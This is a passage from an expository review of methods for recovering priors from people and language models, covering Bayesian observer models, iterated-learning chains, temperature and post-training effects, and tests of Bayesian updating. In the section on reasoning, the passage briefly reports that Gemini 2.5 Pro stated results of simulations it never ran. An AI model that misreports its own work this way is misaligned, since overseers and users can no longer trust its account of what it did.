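The theorems assume that the loss from an error depends only on its size. That assumption fails for a picture framer who has a flat prior but minds a mistake twice as much when the picture is nearly upright. The expected loss of a report depends on the probability of each angle multiplied by the loss from being wrong about it, so the framer behaves exactly like someone who minds all mistakes equally but thinks nearly upright pictures are twice as probable. The two behave alike at every noise level, so the framer's reports leave the same ambiguity as the ice-cream seller's bets, and varying the noise does not resolve it.

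The theorems also assume that people always choose the report with the lowest expected loss. Hahn and colleagues show that unsteady hands and occasional guesses do not affect the results, but their proof doesn't cover someone who reports a sample from her posterior. Her reports have twice the variance, so a researcher who thinks she is reporting the mean will estimate J at half its true value. He will then use the bias formula and recover a prior proportional to √(P × J) instead of P. With a flat prior and the fourfold difference in J above, he will again conclude that she thinks upright bars twice as probable.

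The results apply to judgements of a single continuous quantity, not to discrete hypotheses such as the species of amoebae in the iterated-learning experiments.

### Fitting the models

Researchers usually have to fit observer models to data that don't identify every component. Daunizeau, den Ouden and colleagues (2010), in *Observing the Observer (I)*, describe a general method that combines two models. The perceptual model contains the person's prior and likelihood. The response model contains her loss function and anything else that links her posterior to a measurable response, such as a choice or a reaction time. For any setting of the parameters, the researcher calculates what the person would believe on each trial and how probable her actual response would then be.

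Many parameter settings may fit the responses equally well, so the researcher puts his own prior on the parameters and updates it with Bayes' rule. He does this for each plausible pair of models and compares the pairs by their evidence, which is the probability of all the responses averaged over the parameters. A model that could fit almost any responses scores poorly because it spreads its probability across all of them.

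A decision rule is admissible if no other rule does at least as well in every circumstance and better in some. Daunizeau and colleagues cite the complete class theorem, by which every admissible rule is optimal for at least one combination of prior and loss function, and add that this combination is never unique. This does not contradict Hahn and colleagues, because they consider only loss functions that are powers of the error, whereas the theorem allows any loss function, including the picture framer's.

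The researcher's own prior makes the answer unique, but only by adding an assumption. If he starts out thinking that money is probably worth about the same to the ice-cream seller in any weather, he will conclude that she probably gives rain a probability of about 2/3, and observing more of her bets will not change that conclusion.

The shape of the prior needs constraints too. Manning and colleagues warn that a Bayesian model can explain any bias if its prior can take any shape. Many studies assume a bell curve, which is often too restrictive. Manning and colleagues propose a weighted sum of several bell curves as a compromise.

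A better way to constrain one component is to control it in the experiment. Acerbi, Wolpert and Vijayakumar (2012) did this in *Internal Representations of Temporal Statistics and Feedback Calibrate Motor-Sensory Interval Timing*. People saw a flash after a short interval and held down a mouse button for what they thought was the same time. A bar on the screen then showed their error. The researchers chose how the bar's length depended on the error, which gave people a definite loss to minimise. After hundreds of practice trials, the recovered priors roughly matched the mean, spread and skew of the true distribution of intervals. But their tails were too heavy, and people had trouble with distributions with two peaks.

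### A prior on the screen

People might struggle with a two-peaked prior because they haven't learned it or because they can't calculate with it. To find out which, Acerbi, Vijayakumar and Wolpert (2014), in *On the Origins of Suboptimality in Human Probabilistic Inference*, displayed the prior so that nobody had to learn it. Twenty-four people saw a row of 100 dots representing children in a courtyard. One child, picked at random, had thrown a yellow ball straight ahead. The thrower was more likely to be in a crowded part of the row, so the spacing of the dots showed the prior. Participants saw where the ball had landed and tried to place a cursor over the child who had thrown it, knowing that longer throws were less accurate.

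All participants trained on rows that followed bell curves of different widths. One group then continued with bell curves, another saw other shapes with one peak, and the third saw mostly rows with two peaks.

People correctly relied more on the ball when the throw was short and when the children were widely spread, but they found the thrower less often than an ideal observer would have. Relative to that ideal, they did about as well with two-peaked priors as with bell-shaped ones, which suggests that people's earlier failures with two-peaked priors came mainly from the difficulty of learning them.

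The researchers then compared 24 models of the participants' behaviour. In the model that best described most people, a person misjudges the width of the prior or the relative size of its peaks, has occasional lapses of attention, and chooses each position with probability proportional to its posterior probability raised to a power. For most people this power was above 1. Kirby and his co-authors used the same choice rule for learners between samplers and maximisers. Models in which people sampled directly from the posterior fitted very badly, and those in which they always chose the best position also fitted clearly worse than the best model. Participants also misjudged the accuracy of the throws, some overestimating it and others underestimating it.

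So even with a known prior and a known goal, the researchers had to estimate the person's likelihood and response rule before they could explain her answers. They could then work backwards from each group's answers to recover the priors. The recovered priors matched the ones on the screen very well for bell curves, and with small deviations for the other shapes. This is good evidence that the method can work, but it is less clear how well it would have worked without a stated goal, or without known priors to check the response rule against.

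### Can a Bayesian model fit anything?

Between 2011 and 2013, several critics argued that Bayesian models of the mind are too flexible to tell us much. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A Bayesian model needs a prior, a likelihood and a loss function, and researchers can choose these afresh for each task.
2. With that much freedom, some choice will make almost any behaviour look optimal.
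3. Researchers often make the choice after seeing the data, without measuring the components separately.
4. A good fit is therefore weak evidence that people reason as the model describes.

If this is right, it is also a reason to doubt recovered priors, because a prior chosen to make the model fit may not be one that anyone holds.

Bowers and Davis (2012) give the fullest version in *Bayesian Just-So Stories in Psychology and Neuroscience*. They describe models from several fields that researchers built after the fact, and say that if the data had come out differently, a different Bayesian model would have led to the same conclusion. They add that simpler models often predict much the same behaviour, and that researchers seldom make the comparison. Marcus and Davis, discussed earlier, object to the selection of tasks as well as models. If researchers concentrate on tasks that people do well,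 people will look more rational than they are. Jones and Love (2011), in *Bayesian Fundamentalism or Enlightenment?*, object to explaining behaviour from rational principles alone, without reference to psychological processes, and compare this approach to behaviourism.

Griffiths, Chater and colleagues (2012) replied to Bowers and Davis in *How the Bayesians Got Their Beliefs (and What Those Beliefs Actually Are)*. They accept that Bayesian models have many adjustable parts, but say that neural networks and other kinds of model have just as many, and that these parts are at least explicit in Bayesian models. They also argue that experiments can and do refute particular Bayesian models, but that no experiment could refute the Bayesian framework, just as none could refute the germ theory of disease in general. On the third premise, they point out that Griffiths and Tenenbaum took their priors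 for films and life spans from real-world records. On comparisons with rival models, they cite Lewandowsky and colleagues' experiment, which tested MinK.

They also say that Bayesian modellers aim to explain why people behave as they do, by working out what a good solution to the problem people face would look like, and rarely try to show that people are optimal. Bowers and Davis replied that it is not always clear what such an explanation claims beyond near-optimal performance.

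The comparison with neural networks is a fair defence of Bayesian modelling as a research programme, but it doesn't help to recover a prior, because the equal flexibility of other models doesn't make a recovered prior more trustworthy. Independent measurement is a much better answer. The second group of students provided that support for the recovered prior for pharaohs' reigns, but the prior for time spent on hold had none, so the critics' argument applies to it in full.

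The 2026 theorems bear mainly on the second premise. Suppose an experimenter measures how people misjudge the lengths of lines at one level of noise, and assumes squared error. She can use the bias formula to convert any smooth pattern of bias into a slope for log P at every length, and so into a prior. As the critics say, no such pattern could count against the model.

A second level of noise changes this. The extra data both identify the prior and test the model, because the prior inferred from the first level can be used to predict the biases at the second. If the standard deviation of the noise doubles and is still small, every bias should become about four times as large. If the biases only double, the model cannot fit them with any smooth prior or any exponent.

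Hahn and colleagues' theorems assume that people are Bayesian, and they do not claim to have shown it. They recommend simulating data from the fitted model and checking that its biases and variability match people's. Their theorems also do not address the third premise, which is about what researchers do. Most experimenters who collected data at several noise levels did so for other reasons, and a researcher with data from only one level can still choose the loss function that gives the prior he expected.

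## Iterated learning with language models and the sampling assumption

Replacing people with a language model removes two of the problems with human chains. Every step uses the same weights, so the chain can't mix learners with different priors, and a model that gets a fresh prompt each time can't remember its last answer. The proof that the chain converges to the prior still requires each answer to be a random draw from the posterior. Language models do answer randomly, but their answers aren't necessarily draws from a posterior.

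### Sentences from BERT

Yamakoshi, Griffiths and Hawkins (2022), in *Probing BERT's priors with serial reproduction chains*, ran an early version of the method on BERT, a model that fills in a missing word using the words on both sides of it. They blanked out a random word in a sentence, replaced it with a word drawn from BERT's probabilities for that position, and repeated this many times. In one chain, "food was running short" became "time was running short" and then "time was running out".

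BERT learns to fill each blank separately, so its answers may not fit any single distribution over sentences. Choi and colleagues later found the same problem with newer models. Picking the blank at random at least gives the chain one distribution to converge to. Some chains got stuck, because once a sentence contains "Papua New Guinea" no single word in it is likely to change, so the researchers occasionally blanked out the whole sentence and started again. They collected 5,000 sentences and ranked the words by frequency. This ranking had a correlation of 0.75 with the ranking in BERT's training text, compared with 0.48 for another sampling method. A few sentences were odd, such as "She grew up with three sisters and ten sisters."

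Here the computer drew every word from BERT's own probabilities, so the researchers didn't have to assume a response rule. They do have to assume one in later experiments, which treat the model as a participant who reads some evidence and states a conclusion.

### GPT-4 as the participant

In *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning*, Zhu and Griffiths (2024) gave GPT-4 tasks that psychologists had already used with people. They ran 100 chains of 12 steps for each task at a temperature of 1. They assumed that in-context learning works roughly like Bayesian inference.

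The distributions of GPT-4's final answers had peaks that matched those of people's answers for films, poems, life spans and the other everyday quantities. The rest of the distribution sometimes differed, especially for the pharaohs, where GPT-4's predictions were more realistic than people's. Zhu and Griffiths compared the distributions by eye because they had the human data only as published graphs.

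The causal task was about a gene and a protein. GPT-4 read how many of 16 DNA fragments had the gene switched on without the protein, and how many of another 16 had it on with the protein. It then estimated how often the gene would come on without the protein (call this w₀), and how often the protein would switch on a gene that was off (w₁). The computer generated the next set of fragments from those two estimates. Without the protein, each fragment had the gene on with probability w₀. With it, the probability was

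1 − (1 − w₀)(1 − w₁)

If GPT-4 answered 0.3 and 0.7, for example, the probability with the protein was 0.79, or about 13 fragments in 16. In a second version, the protein could only switch the gene off, and this probability was w₀(1 − w₁).

The recovered priors looked like those from an earlier experiment with people. Zhu and Griffiths also tested whether these priors could predict further answers. They asked GPT-4 for new causal judgements from groups of 8, 16 or 32 fragments, and compared its answers with those of a Bayesian model that used one of three priors. These were a uniform prior, the prior recovered from the chains, and a "sparse and strong" prior from research on people, which favours a single cause that nearly always works.

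| Protein's effect | Measure | Uniform | Sparse and strong | Recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switches gene on | Correlation | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| Switches gene on | Typical error | 0.21 | 0.25 | 0.19 |
| Switches gene off | Correlation | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.79 |
| Switches gene off | Typical error | 0.26 | 0.29 | 0.27 |

The recovered prior did best on three of the four measures, but the uniform prior had the smaller error when the protein switched the gene off. Most of the differences between the two priors are small. The model also predicted the mean of the posterior, whereas the chain relies on GPT-4 reporting random draws from it. If GPT-4 did that, its single answers would scatter around the mean even if the prior were exactly right. So the check gives the recovered priors only weak support.

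In the coin task, GPT-4 read the result of ten flips and predicted the number of heads in 100 more. The computer then simulated ten flips of a coin with the predicted proportion of heads to produce the next prompt. By the twelfth step, most answers were close to 0 or 100. If this U-shaped distribution is GPT-4's prior, then GPT-4 expects almost every coin to land the same way nearly every time.

### The false prior

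Cui and Yu (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?*, found this implausible and proposed another explanation. Suppose a model just repeats the proportion it has seen. After 7 heads in 10 flips, it predicts 70 in 100. The computer then flips a coin ten times with a 0.7 chance of heads and gets, say, 8 heads, so the model predicts 80. The prediction can change each round until the computer flips ten heads or ten tails. After ten heads, the model predicts 100, so every later flip is a head and the prediction stays at 100. After ten tails, it stays at zero for the same reason.

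Every such chain therefore ends at all heads or all tails, and the starting point determines the odds. A coin with an x in 10 chance of heads gives x heads in ten flips on average, so the average over many chains doesn't change from one step to the next. If the chains start at 7 heads and a fraction p of them end at 10 while the rest end at 0, then

10 × p + 0 × (1 − p) = 7

and p is 0.7. Zhu and Griffiths started their chains from coins with a 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7 chance of heads. With equal numbers of each, a model that repeats proportions would have produced a symmetrical U, with half the chains at each end.

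The U would not be evidence of what the model expects of coins. The observed proportion is the maximum-likelihood estimate, the value that makes the evidence most probable, and it does not depend on any prior. A maximiser with a flat prior would give the same answers. A researcher who mistook this maximiser for a sampler would conclude that it expected two-headed coins, when in fact it considered every bias equally likely.

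A temperature of 1 does not prevent this. At that setting the program picks tokens according to the model's probabilities, so if the model gives "70" a probability of 0.99, the program will nearly always print "70". That output is not a mistake, because the task is to make a prediction and 70 is a very good one.

As a simple test, Cui and Yu proposed starting chains from different numbers of heads and comparing where they end up. A sampler's chains should all settle into the same distribution, whereas if a model repeats proportions, where its chains end up should depend on where they began. They ran the test on six models at a temperature of 1.

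| Model | Where the coin chains ended |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | At all heads or all tails, with the share at all heads rising with the starting number, as the formula predicts |
| GPT-4o | At all heads, from any start |
| Gemma 2 2B | A similar pattern, but avoiding all heads |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3 Haiku | In a bell shape around one-half, from any start |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Mostly at low proportions of heads, from any start |

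GPT-4o's result shows that where a chain ends may have little to do with the model's beliefs about coins. The model avoided predicting zero heads, so chains could leave ten tails but not ten heads, and eventually all of them stayed at ten heads. Cui and Yu suggest that GPT-4o and Gemma mostly repeat the proportion of heads they are shown and depart from it only in special cases, such as when every flip has come up the same.

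They also ran chains on the life-span question. All the models settled into much the same distribution from any starting age. None of them followed the maximum-likelihood rule, which would predict that the man will die at his present age.

The original GPT-4 was not among the six, so the experiment shows how its U-shaped result could have arisen but not that it did arise that way.

### What the start-value test can detect

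The test assumes that a sampler's chain has had time to forget its start, and this may take much longer than 12 steps. Diaconis, Khare and Saloff-Coste (2008), in *Gibbs Sampling, Exponential Families and Orthogonal Polynomials*, worked out the exact speed for chains of this kind. If the prior is a Beta distribution with parameters a and b, and each step shows n flips, the average distance from the prior's mean shrinks at every step by the factor

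n / (n + a + b)

A true sampler with a strongly U-shaped prior might have a and b both equal to 0.1. With ten flips the factor is 10/10.2, or about 0.98, so 79 per cent of the starting offset remains after 12 steps. By then, the sampler's chains that started at 7 heads will average 6.6, while those of a model that repeats proportions will average 7. With 100 chains, chance alone moves the average by about 0.4 in either direction, which is as large as the difference between these two averages. The sampler's offset would take 117 steps to fall below a tenth of its original size.

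Cui and Yu do not give the length of their chains. If they used about 12 steps, as Zhu and Griffiths did, GPT-4o mini's dependence on its starting point would be hard to distinguish from that of a sampler whose prior favours biased coins. A bell-shaped prior is much easier to recognise because, with a and b both equal to 5, the effect of the starting point halves at every step and is almost gone by the twelfth.

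Showing fewer flips would help distinguish the sampler with the U-shaped prior from a model that repeats proportions. If each prompt reported a single flip, the sampler would keep only 11 per cent of its offset after 12 steps, while the other model would keep all of its offset.

A model that passes the test may still not be a sampler. Suppose it always reports the mean of its posterior, so it gives the same answer whenever it sees the same evidence. The average of its chain approaches the prior's mean exactly as fast as a sampler's, but the chain settles into a narrower distribution. With a and b both equal to 5, the prior has a standard deviation of 0.15, while the long-run answers have a standard deviation of 0.09. The bell shapes from the two Claude models could be too narrow for this reason. In the life-span task, a model that answered "78" for every man under 78 would also produce a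 chain that soon stopped depending on its starting age, so Cui and Yu go too far when they take the results of that task as a sign of random decisions.

A researcher can test sampling better without a chain, by showing the model 7 heads in 10 flips in a hundred separate conversations and measuring how much its answers vary. If the model samples from its posterior, its answers should have a standard deviation of about 14 heads in 100 with the U-shaped prior, and about 13 with a flat one. If it repeats the observed proportion or reports the posterior mean, its answers will hardly vary.

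### Does the objection apply to people?

Zhu and Griffiths describe GPT-4's U-shaped result on the coin task as a match for human priors. However, the human chains they show for comparison come from a task about words. When people did the coin task, their chains showed the opposite pattern.

Both experiments are in Reali and Griffiths (2009), *The evolution of frequency distributions*. In the coin experiment, 50 people formed ten families of five generations. The first person in each family saw ten flips, nine of which came up the same way because the experimenter had secretly switched to a two-headed or two-tailed coin partway through. Each person then predicted ten more flips, and those predictions set the proportion of heads that the next person saw. People who repeated proportions would mostly have stayed near nine to one or moved to ten to zero. In nine of the ten families, the predictions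 moved towards an even split. The best-fitting prior was bell-shaped, with a and b both about 4.4, and a sampler with that prior keeps only 4 per cent of the initial distance from an even split after five steps. So the objection does not apply to this result, and GPT-4 did not behave like people in this task.

The U shape came from an experiment in which people learned invented names for objects. Each object had two names. A learner heard an object named ten times, with the two names in some proportion, then chose between them ten times. By the fourth generation, every family used just one name for each object. If people merely chose each name as often as they had heard it, the proportions would drift as in Cui and Yu's example and eventually reach the extremes, but too slowly to explain this result. Starting from five uses of each name, drift would have eliminated one of them in only about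 15 per cent of chains by the fourth generation.

People evidently favour consistent naming, but it is less clear that this preference is a prior. Reali and Griffiths found that samplers fitted the answers better than maximisers did, but they did not test learners that fall between the two. In *The cognitive roots of regularization in language*, Ferdinand, Kirby and Smith (2017) separated how people encode frequencies from how they produce their answers, and found that only the changes in production made the output more regular. If that is also true of the naming experiment, the U shape describes a response rule rather than a prior.

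### Temperature

Even when a model samples from its posterior, the temperature setting can change the prior that the chain recovers. In the marble game with a prior of 0.8, halving the temperature lowers the recovered value to about 0.75 if the marbles are 90 per cent reliable, but raises it to 0.93 if they are 60 per cent reliable. With the 90 per cent reliable marbles, raising the temperature to 2 also lowers the recovered value, to 0.70.

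These figures are exact only if each answer is a single token. Ansari (2026) points out in *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* that the program applies the temperature at each token, so it does not simply rescale the probabilities of complete numbers. Suppose a model writes numbers one digit at a time and gives 41 a probability of 0.4, and 52 and 57 a probability of 0.3 each.

| Answer | Temperature 1 | 0.5, if it acted on whole answers | 0.5, acting on each digit |
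|---|---|---|---|
| 41 | 0.40 | 0.47 | 0.31 |
| 52 | 0.30 | 0.26 | 0.35 |
| 57 | 0.30 | 0.26 | 0.35 |

The first digit is more likely to be 5 than 4, and a lower temperature increases this difference before the model generates the second digit, so the most probable answer becomes the least probable. A researcher therefore can't correct for temperature by raising the counts of whole answers to a power. If the model writes out its reasoning first, the temperature also affects every token of that reasoning.

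This problem disappears at a temperature of 1, because multiplying the probabilities of the digits gives the model's own probability for the number. Some services also discard the least likely tokens before sampling. In Ansari's experiments, sampling only from the most likely tokens that together made up 95 per cent of the probability had a small effect.

### How post-training narrows the answers

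Ansari measured how models respond when asked for a random whole number. He calculated the probability of each number from the model's output instead of collecting samples, and compared base models, which have only had pretraining, with versions tuned to follow instructions. The tuned version was further from uniform in all 15 pairs. In one Gemma 3 model, for a choice from 1 to 30, the share of probability that would have to move to make the distribution uniform rose from 0.135 in the base version to 0.966 in the tuned one. When the response had to begin with "Answer:", the tuned model picked 17 practically every time. Tuned models also almost never chose the lowest or highest number allowed. GPT-4o's tendency to avoid predicting zero heads may be similar.

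Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, told GPT-4o to produce A 70 per cent of the time and B 30 per cent. It produced A in all 200 attempts at a temperature of 1. When they asked it to describe the distribution instead, it correctly gave probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3.

They also measured the distance between OLMo 2's answers and the requested distributions at successive stages of its training. On a scale from 0 to 1, the distance was 0.24 after pretraining, 0.32 after training on example responses, 0.41 after training on preferences and 0.44 after training on problems with checkable answers. More training does not always increase this distance. It was 0.20 for the original Qwen2.5 and 0.17 for a version with extra pretraining, much of it on code, but 0.54 for the instruction-tuned version.

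Models differ in which stage of post-training reduces variety the most. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) used 15 tasks to measure how much repeated responses from versions of Olmo 3 varied in meaning. The version trained to reason step by step lost 62 per cent of its variety when it learned from example responses, most of which came from two other models. Switching off its reasoning did not restore the variety. The version trained on a broader mix lost 38 per cent at the same stage and another 23 per cent when it learned from preferences.

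In a chain, this narrowing makes a model act less like a sampler and more like a maximiser, which in the marble game can shift the result from 0.8 to 0.5. A base model and its tuned version could therefore yield quite different recovered priors even if tuning left the underlying prior unchanged. However, these experiments mostly asked for random picks or open-ended text, and a model might narrow its answers less, or more, when drawing a conclusion from evidence.

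Raising the temperature is not a practical remedy. GPT-4o would have needed a temperature of about 17 to give the right proportions for some of the distributions in Jang and colleagues' experiments, and the highest setting available was 2. Running a chain doesn't necessarily help. When Choi and colleagues tried to use a chain to draw numbers evenly from 0 to 99, it largely corrected the uneven choices of a base Llama model, but the tuned version's bias carried over into the chain.

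Other remedies aim to improve the sampling itself. In *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models* (2026), researchers trained models to sample from mathematical distributions, and the models also got better at sampling from distributions they had not been trained on. But the training might also alter the prior that a researcher wants to measure. *Flipping Against All Odds* (2025) describes a method that does not change the model's weights. It adapts rejection sampling, in which a program proposes random values and keeps or discards each one so that the kept values follow the target distribution. In the adapted version, the model decides whether to keep each value, following instructions in plain language, and its simulated coin flips come closer to the requested bias.

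Both methods were built for distributions that the user describes, but in iterated learning the model must sample from its own posterior, which nobody has written down. A researcher could ask the model to state its full posterior and have a computer draw from it. That would make the sampling step valid, but the chain would then depend on stated probabilities, which iterated learning was designed to avoid.

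### The experimenter's likelihood

The chain also requires the model to assume the same likelihood that the experimenter uses to generate the evidence. For films, Zhu and Griffiths drew each new running total uniformly between zero and the last predicted gross. They wrote in the prompt that nobody knew how long the film had been showing, but this doesn't imply that every running total is equally likely.

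Suppose a model assumes, as Marcus and Davis's criticism suggests it should, that people usually hear about films late in their earnings. With the likelihood used earlier, 2t/x² for a film that finally earns x, its posterior is proportional to P(x)/x². A model with the prior P(x)/x and the experimenter's likelihood of 1/x would have the same posterior. The two models would give identical answers, so both chains settle at P(x)/x, which is the second model's prior but not the first's. Relative to films that earn $30 million, films that earn $300 million would appear ten times rarer than they are under the first model's actual prior, P(x).

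The likelihood matters even more for events that have not happened yet. When Zhu and Griffiths asked GPT-4 directly for the date of superhuman AI, its replies were mostly apologies or vague ranges, so they used a chain of prompts. In each prompt, they told GPT-4 to suppose that AI would reach human level by a certain year and asked when it would surpass people in every area. They then drew the year for the next prompt uniformly at random between 2024 and the answer. The median answer at the end was 2042. Similar chains gave 2045 for zero carbon emissions, given a supposed date for fully renewable energy, and 2050 for a colony on Mars, given a supposed date for one on the Moon. These results describe GPT-4 as it was in 2024.

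These dates are the medians of GPT-4's priors only if it assumed that human-level AI was equally likely to arrive at any time between 2024 and the arrival of superhuman AI, and it had no particular reason to assume this. If GPT-4 simply added nine or ten years to whatever date it read, the median answer in a long chain would be 2024 plus about 1.9 times the gap, which is 2041 for a gap of nine years and 2043 for ten. An answer of 2042 might reflect how long GPT-4 expected the step from human-level to superhuman AI to take, rather than when it expected superhuman AI to arrive. If the researchers had set the earliest year at 2030, the same rule would have produced a date of about 2048.

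## Whether language models update by Bayes' rule

Most of the methods described so far recover a prior by undoing Bayes' rule, so they get the prior wrong if the person or model did not update by that rule. Suppose Anna sees four heads in a row but reacts as if she had seen two, so her odds that the coin is two-headed go from 1:99 to 4:99 instead of 16:99. An observer who assumes she followed Bayes' rule will divide her final odds by 16 and put her prior at about 1 in 400, when it was 1 in 100.

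People who call language models Bayesian do not always mean the same thing. Some are proposing a theory of why in-context learning works. In the best-known version, which Xie and colleagues put forward in 2021, every document in the training text has a hidden concept that shapes its wording. The best possible prediction of the next word is then

P(next | text) = Σ_c P(next | text, c) × P(c | text)

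where c runs over the concepts. P(c | text) is a posterior, and the prior is how common each concept was in the training text. If a prompt lists a few English words with their French translations, "translation list" becomes a very probable concept, so the model goes on translating. But the formula describes a perfect predictor. A real network only approximates one, and post-training then rewards it for other things.

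Others mean that when a model reads new evidence, its probabilities change by about the right amount. This is the claim that matters for recovering priors, and experiments can test it whether or not the theory is correct.

The weakest claim is that Bayes' rule is a convenient standard of comparison. *BASIL* (2025), a study of models' tendency to agree with the user, compares models' stated posteriors with those that Bayes' rule gives from their stated priors. It does not assume that either number corresponds to anything inside the model.

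### The martingale test

Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, tested whether models behave like Bayesians without needing to know a model's prior. They used exchangeable data, which is data whose order carries no information, such as repeated flips of one coin. Bruno de Finetti proved that predictions about an endless series of flips don't depend on the flips' order if and only if they match those of a Bayesian with some prior over the coin's bias. If a model's predictions do depend on the order, it has no such prior for a researcher to recover.

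Comparing every possible order of the data would take far too long, so Falck and colleagues checked a consequence called the martingale property. This property requires an agent's current prediction to equal the average of its later predictions, taken over the data it expects to see in between.

Suppose a Bayesian with a flat prior sees 7 heads in 10 flips. She gives the next flip a probability of (7 + 1) / (10 + 2), or 2/3, of landing heads. If it does, her next prediction will be 9/13, and if it lands tails, 8/13. The average is

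2/3 × 9/13 + 1/3 × 8/13 = 2/3

Suppose another model also starts at 2/3 but moves to 0.75 after a head and 0.60 after a tail. Weighted by the model's own probabilities of heads and tails, these average 0.70. The model therefore gives the twelfth flip a higher chance of heads than the eleventh, although the coin is the same and the model has learned nothing new.

Falck and colleagues showed models real data, had them generate more data one item at a time, and repeated this many times to see whether the averages drifted. After seeing 50 coin flips, most models passed this test when they generated 25 more, with GPT-4 as the main exception. Failures were more common with 100 more flips. With numbers drawn from a bell curve, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also failed on a medical task in which a symptom raised the probability of a disease from 0.3 to 0.7. Falck and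 colleagues concluded that in-context learning is not Bayesian.

The long runs are the weaker part of this evidence. Falck and colleagues point out that small chances of a slip add up. A model that slips on 1 per cent of items will slip at least once in 63 per cent of 100-item runs, compared with 22 per cent of 25-item runs. The failures in short runs are harder to dismiss, but they may come from how the models answer rather than how they update. If a model had the right posterior after 7 heads in 10 but squared its odds before answering, it would predict heads with probability 0.80, and its next prediction would average 0.81. Post-training can sharpen answers in this way, and Falck and colleagues suggest that instruction tuning may explain why GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did worse on the coins than the largest GPT-3.

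Passing the test doesn't prove that a model is Bayesian either. A model that just repeats the observed proportion, as in Cui and Yu's example, would also pass, because its predictions don't drift on average.

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *From Drift to Coherence*, avoided some of the sampling noise by using multiple-choice questions and reading the exact probability of each option. They told Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 3 7B to answer the same question repeatedly, one letter per line, so the only new data were the model's own earlier answers. Llama's probabilities drifted for about the first five answers and then settled. The drift was much smaller when the list began with five answers the model had given separately.

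Kim and colleagues regard the settled probabilities as the model's true belief, but their accuracy figures make this doubtful. On a test of common sense, Llama got 78 per cent of the questions right when asked directly, but the answers it settled on were right only 50 per cent of the time, unless the list began with the five separate answers. A model might settle only because it copies the mix of letters already in the text. The drift may well be temporary, but this experiment doesn't show how models react to outside evidence.

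### How far the probabilities move

*Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2025) compares each model's updates with those implied by its own likelihoods. In one example, the model completes a sentence about the speaker's favourite author, and the researchers record the probabilities of "William Shakespeare" and "Jane Austen". They then add a remark that the speaker prefers social observers and record the probabilities again. The observed update is the change in the log odds. To calculate the update Bayes' rule predicts, they put each author's name before the remark and compare how probable the remark is after each one.

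The Bayesian Coherence Coefficient is the correlation between the observed and expected updates, calculated over 6,460 cases. For a perfect Bayesian, the two would be equal, and a graph of one against the other would have a slope of 1.

| Model | Parameters, billions | Correlation | Slope | Updates in the right direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.14 | 0.48 | 0.35 | 64% |
| Falcon 3 | 1.67 | 0.59 | 0.30 | 70% |
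| Llama 3 | 8.03 | 0.74 | 0.46 | 75% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 14.77 | 0.74 | 0.48 | 76% |

These were all base models. The larger ones were more consistent, but even the best updated less than half as far as its own likelihoods implied, and about a quarter of its updates were in the wrong direction. Imran and colleagues could not fully explain the low slopes. One possible reason is that the probability of a remark depends on its exact words as well as its meaning, which would add noise to the expected updates and so flatten the slope.

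In *BayesBench*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) tested seven instruction-tuned models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. They showed each model 100 coin flips, one at a time, and measured the probability it gave to heads on the next flip. The smaller models' probabilities often stayed too close to one-half, while the larger models' frequently moved too far towards 0 or 1. The smaller models could also give visibly different probabilities when shown all the flips in a single prompt.

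An unusual prior is unlikely to explain why the larger models' predictions were too extreme. After 75 heads in 100 flips, a Bayesian whose Beta prior favours neither side must give heads a probability between 0.5 and 0.75. The prompt asked the models to predict the next flip, and the best prediction is "heads", so the larger models may have been reporting a choice instead of a probability. If they favoured the likelier side by squaring the odds, for example, 0.75 would become 0.90.

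Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025) reported more favourable results in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*. The models they tested broadly followed Bayes' rule on coin flips, and most of the errors came from biased priors rather than faulty updates. If that is typical, it would help anyone trying to recover priors, because unexpected answers would usually reflect the model's prior.

Language models probably don't typically update by Bayes' rule on harder tasks. In *Miscalibrated Belief Updates in LLM Agents under Strategic Uncertainty*, Ilanyan and Jain collected 1,084 beliefs about opponents' hands from Llama 3.1 70B in games of poker. The beliefs stayed closer to what the cards alone implied than to what a Bayesian would infer after seeing the opponent's actions. In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026), models' updating got worse as interactions went on.

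Reasoning models made the opposite mistake in *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026). They overreacted to new data, and the first result seems to have overwritten most of the prior. A researcher who looked only at their later answers would find little evidence of that prior.

### Reasoning, and separate conversations

Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, compared models with and without step-by-step reasoning on two tasks. In the first, the model played 20 Questions about animals, and the researchers checked its probabilities against those that Bayes' rule gives from its own likelihoods. The second was set in an invented world of proteins, and the prompt supplied the prior and everything needed to calculate the likelihoods.

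Without reasoning, all five models went badly wrong on both tasks after a few pieces of evidence. With reasoning switched on, the three models that supported it calculated nearly exact posteriors for the proteins. The best of them, Gemma 4 31B, also stayed mostly consistent for up to ten questions about animals. In a harder protein world, where the likelihoods had no exact formula, Gemini 2.5 Pro reported the results of simulations it had never run. When allowed to run code, it wrote a real simulation and came close to the correct posterior.

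So a good reasoning model can apply Bayes' rule when the prompt supplies the numbers and asks for a posterior. It may not do so when it has to provide the prior and the likelihood itself, as when it predicts how much a film will earn. The animal game is more like the film prediction, and the models were less consistent there. *Reasoning aligns language models to human cognition* (2026) finds that reasoning makes models accumulate evidence more like people do, and people don't necessarily follow Bayes' rule.

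Filbry and colleagues also checked whether the probabilities a model states are consistent with one another. Suppose someone gives rain a probability of 0.7 and no rain a probability of 0.5. By Ramsey's reasoning, she should pay 70 pence for a ticket that pays £1 if it rains and 50 pence for one that pays £1 if it doesn't. She then spends £1.20 and gets £1 back whatever the weather. Philosophers call a set of bets that guarantees a loss a Dutch book, and one can be constructed whenever someone's probabilities break the basic axioms of probability.

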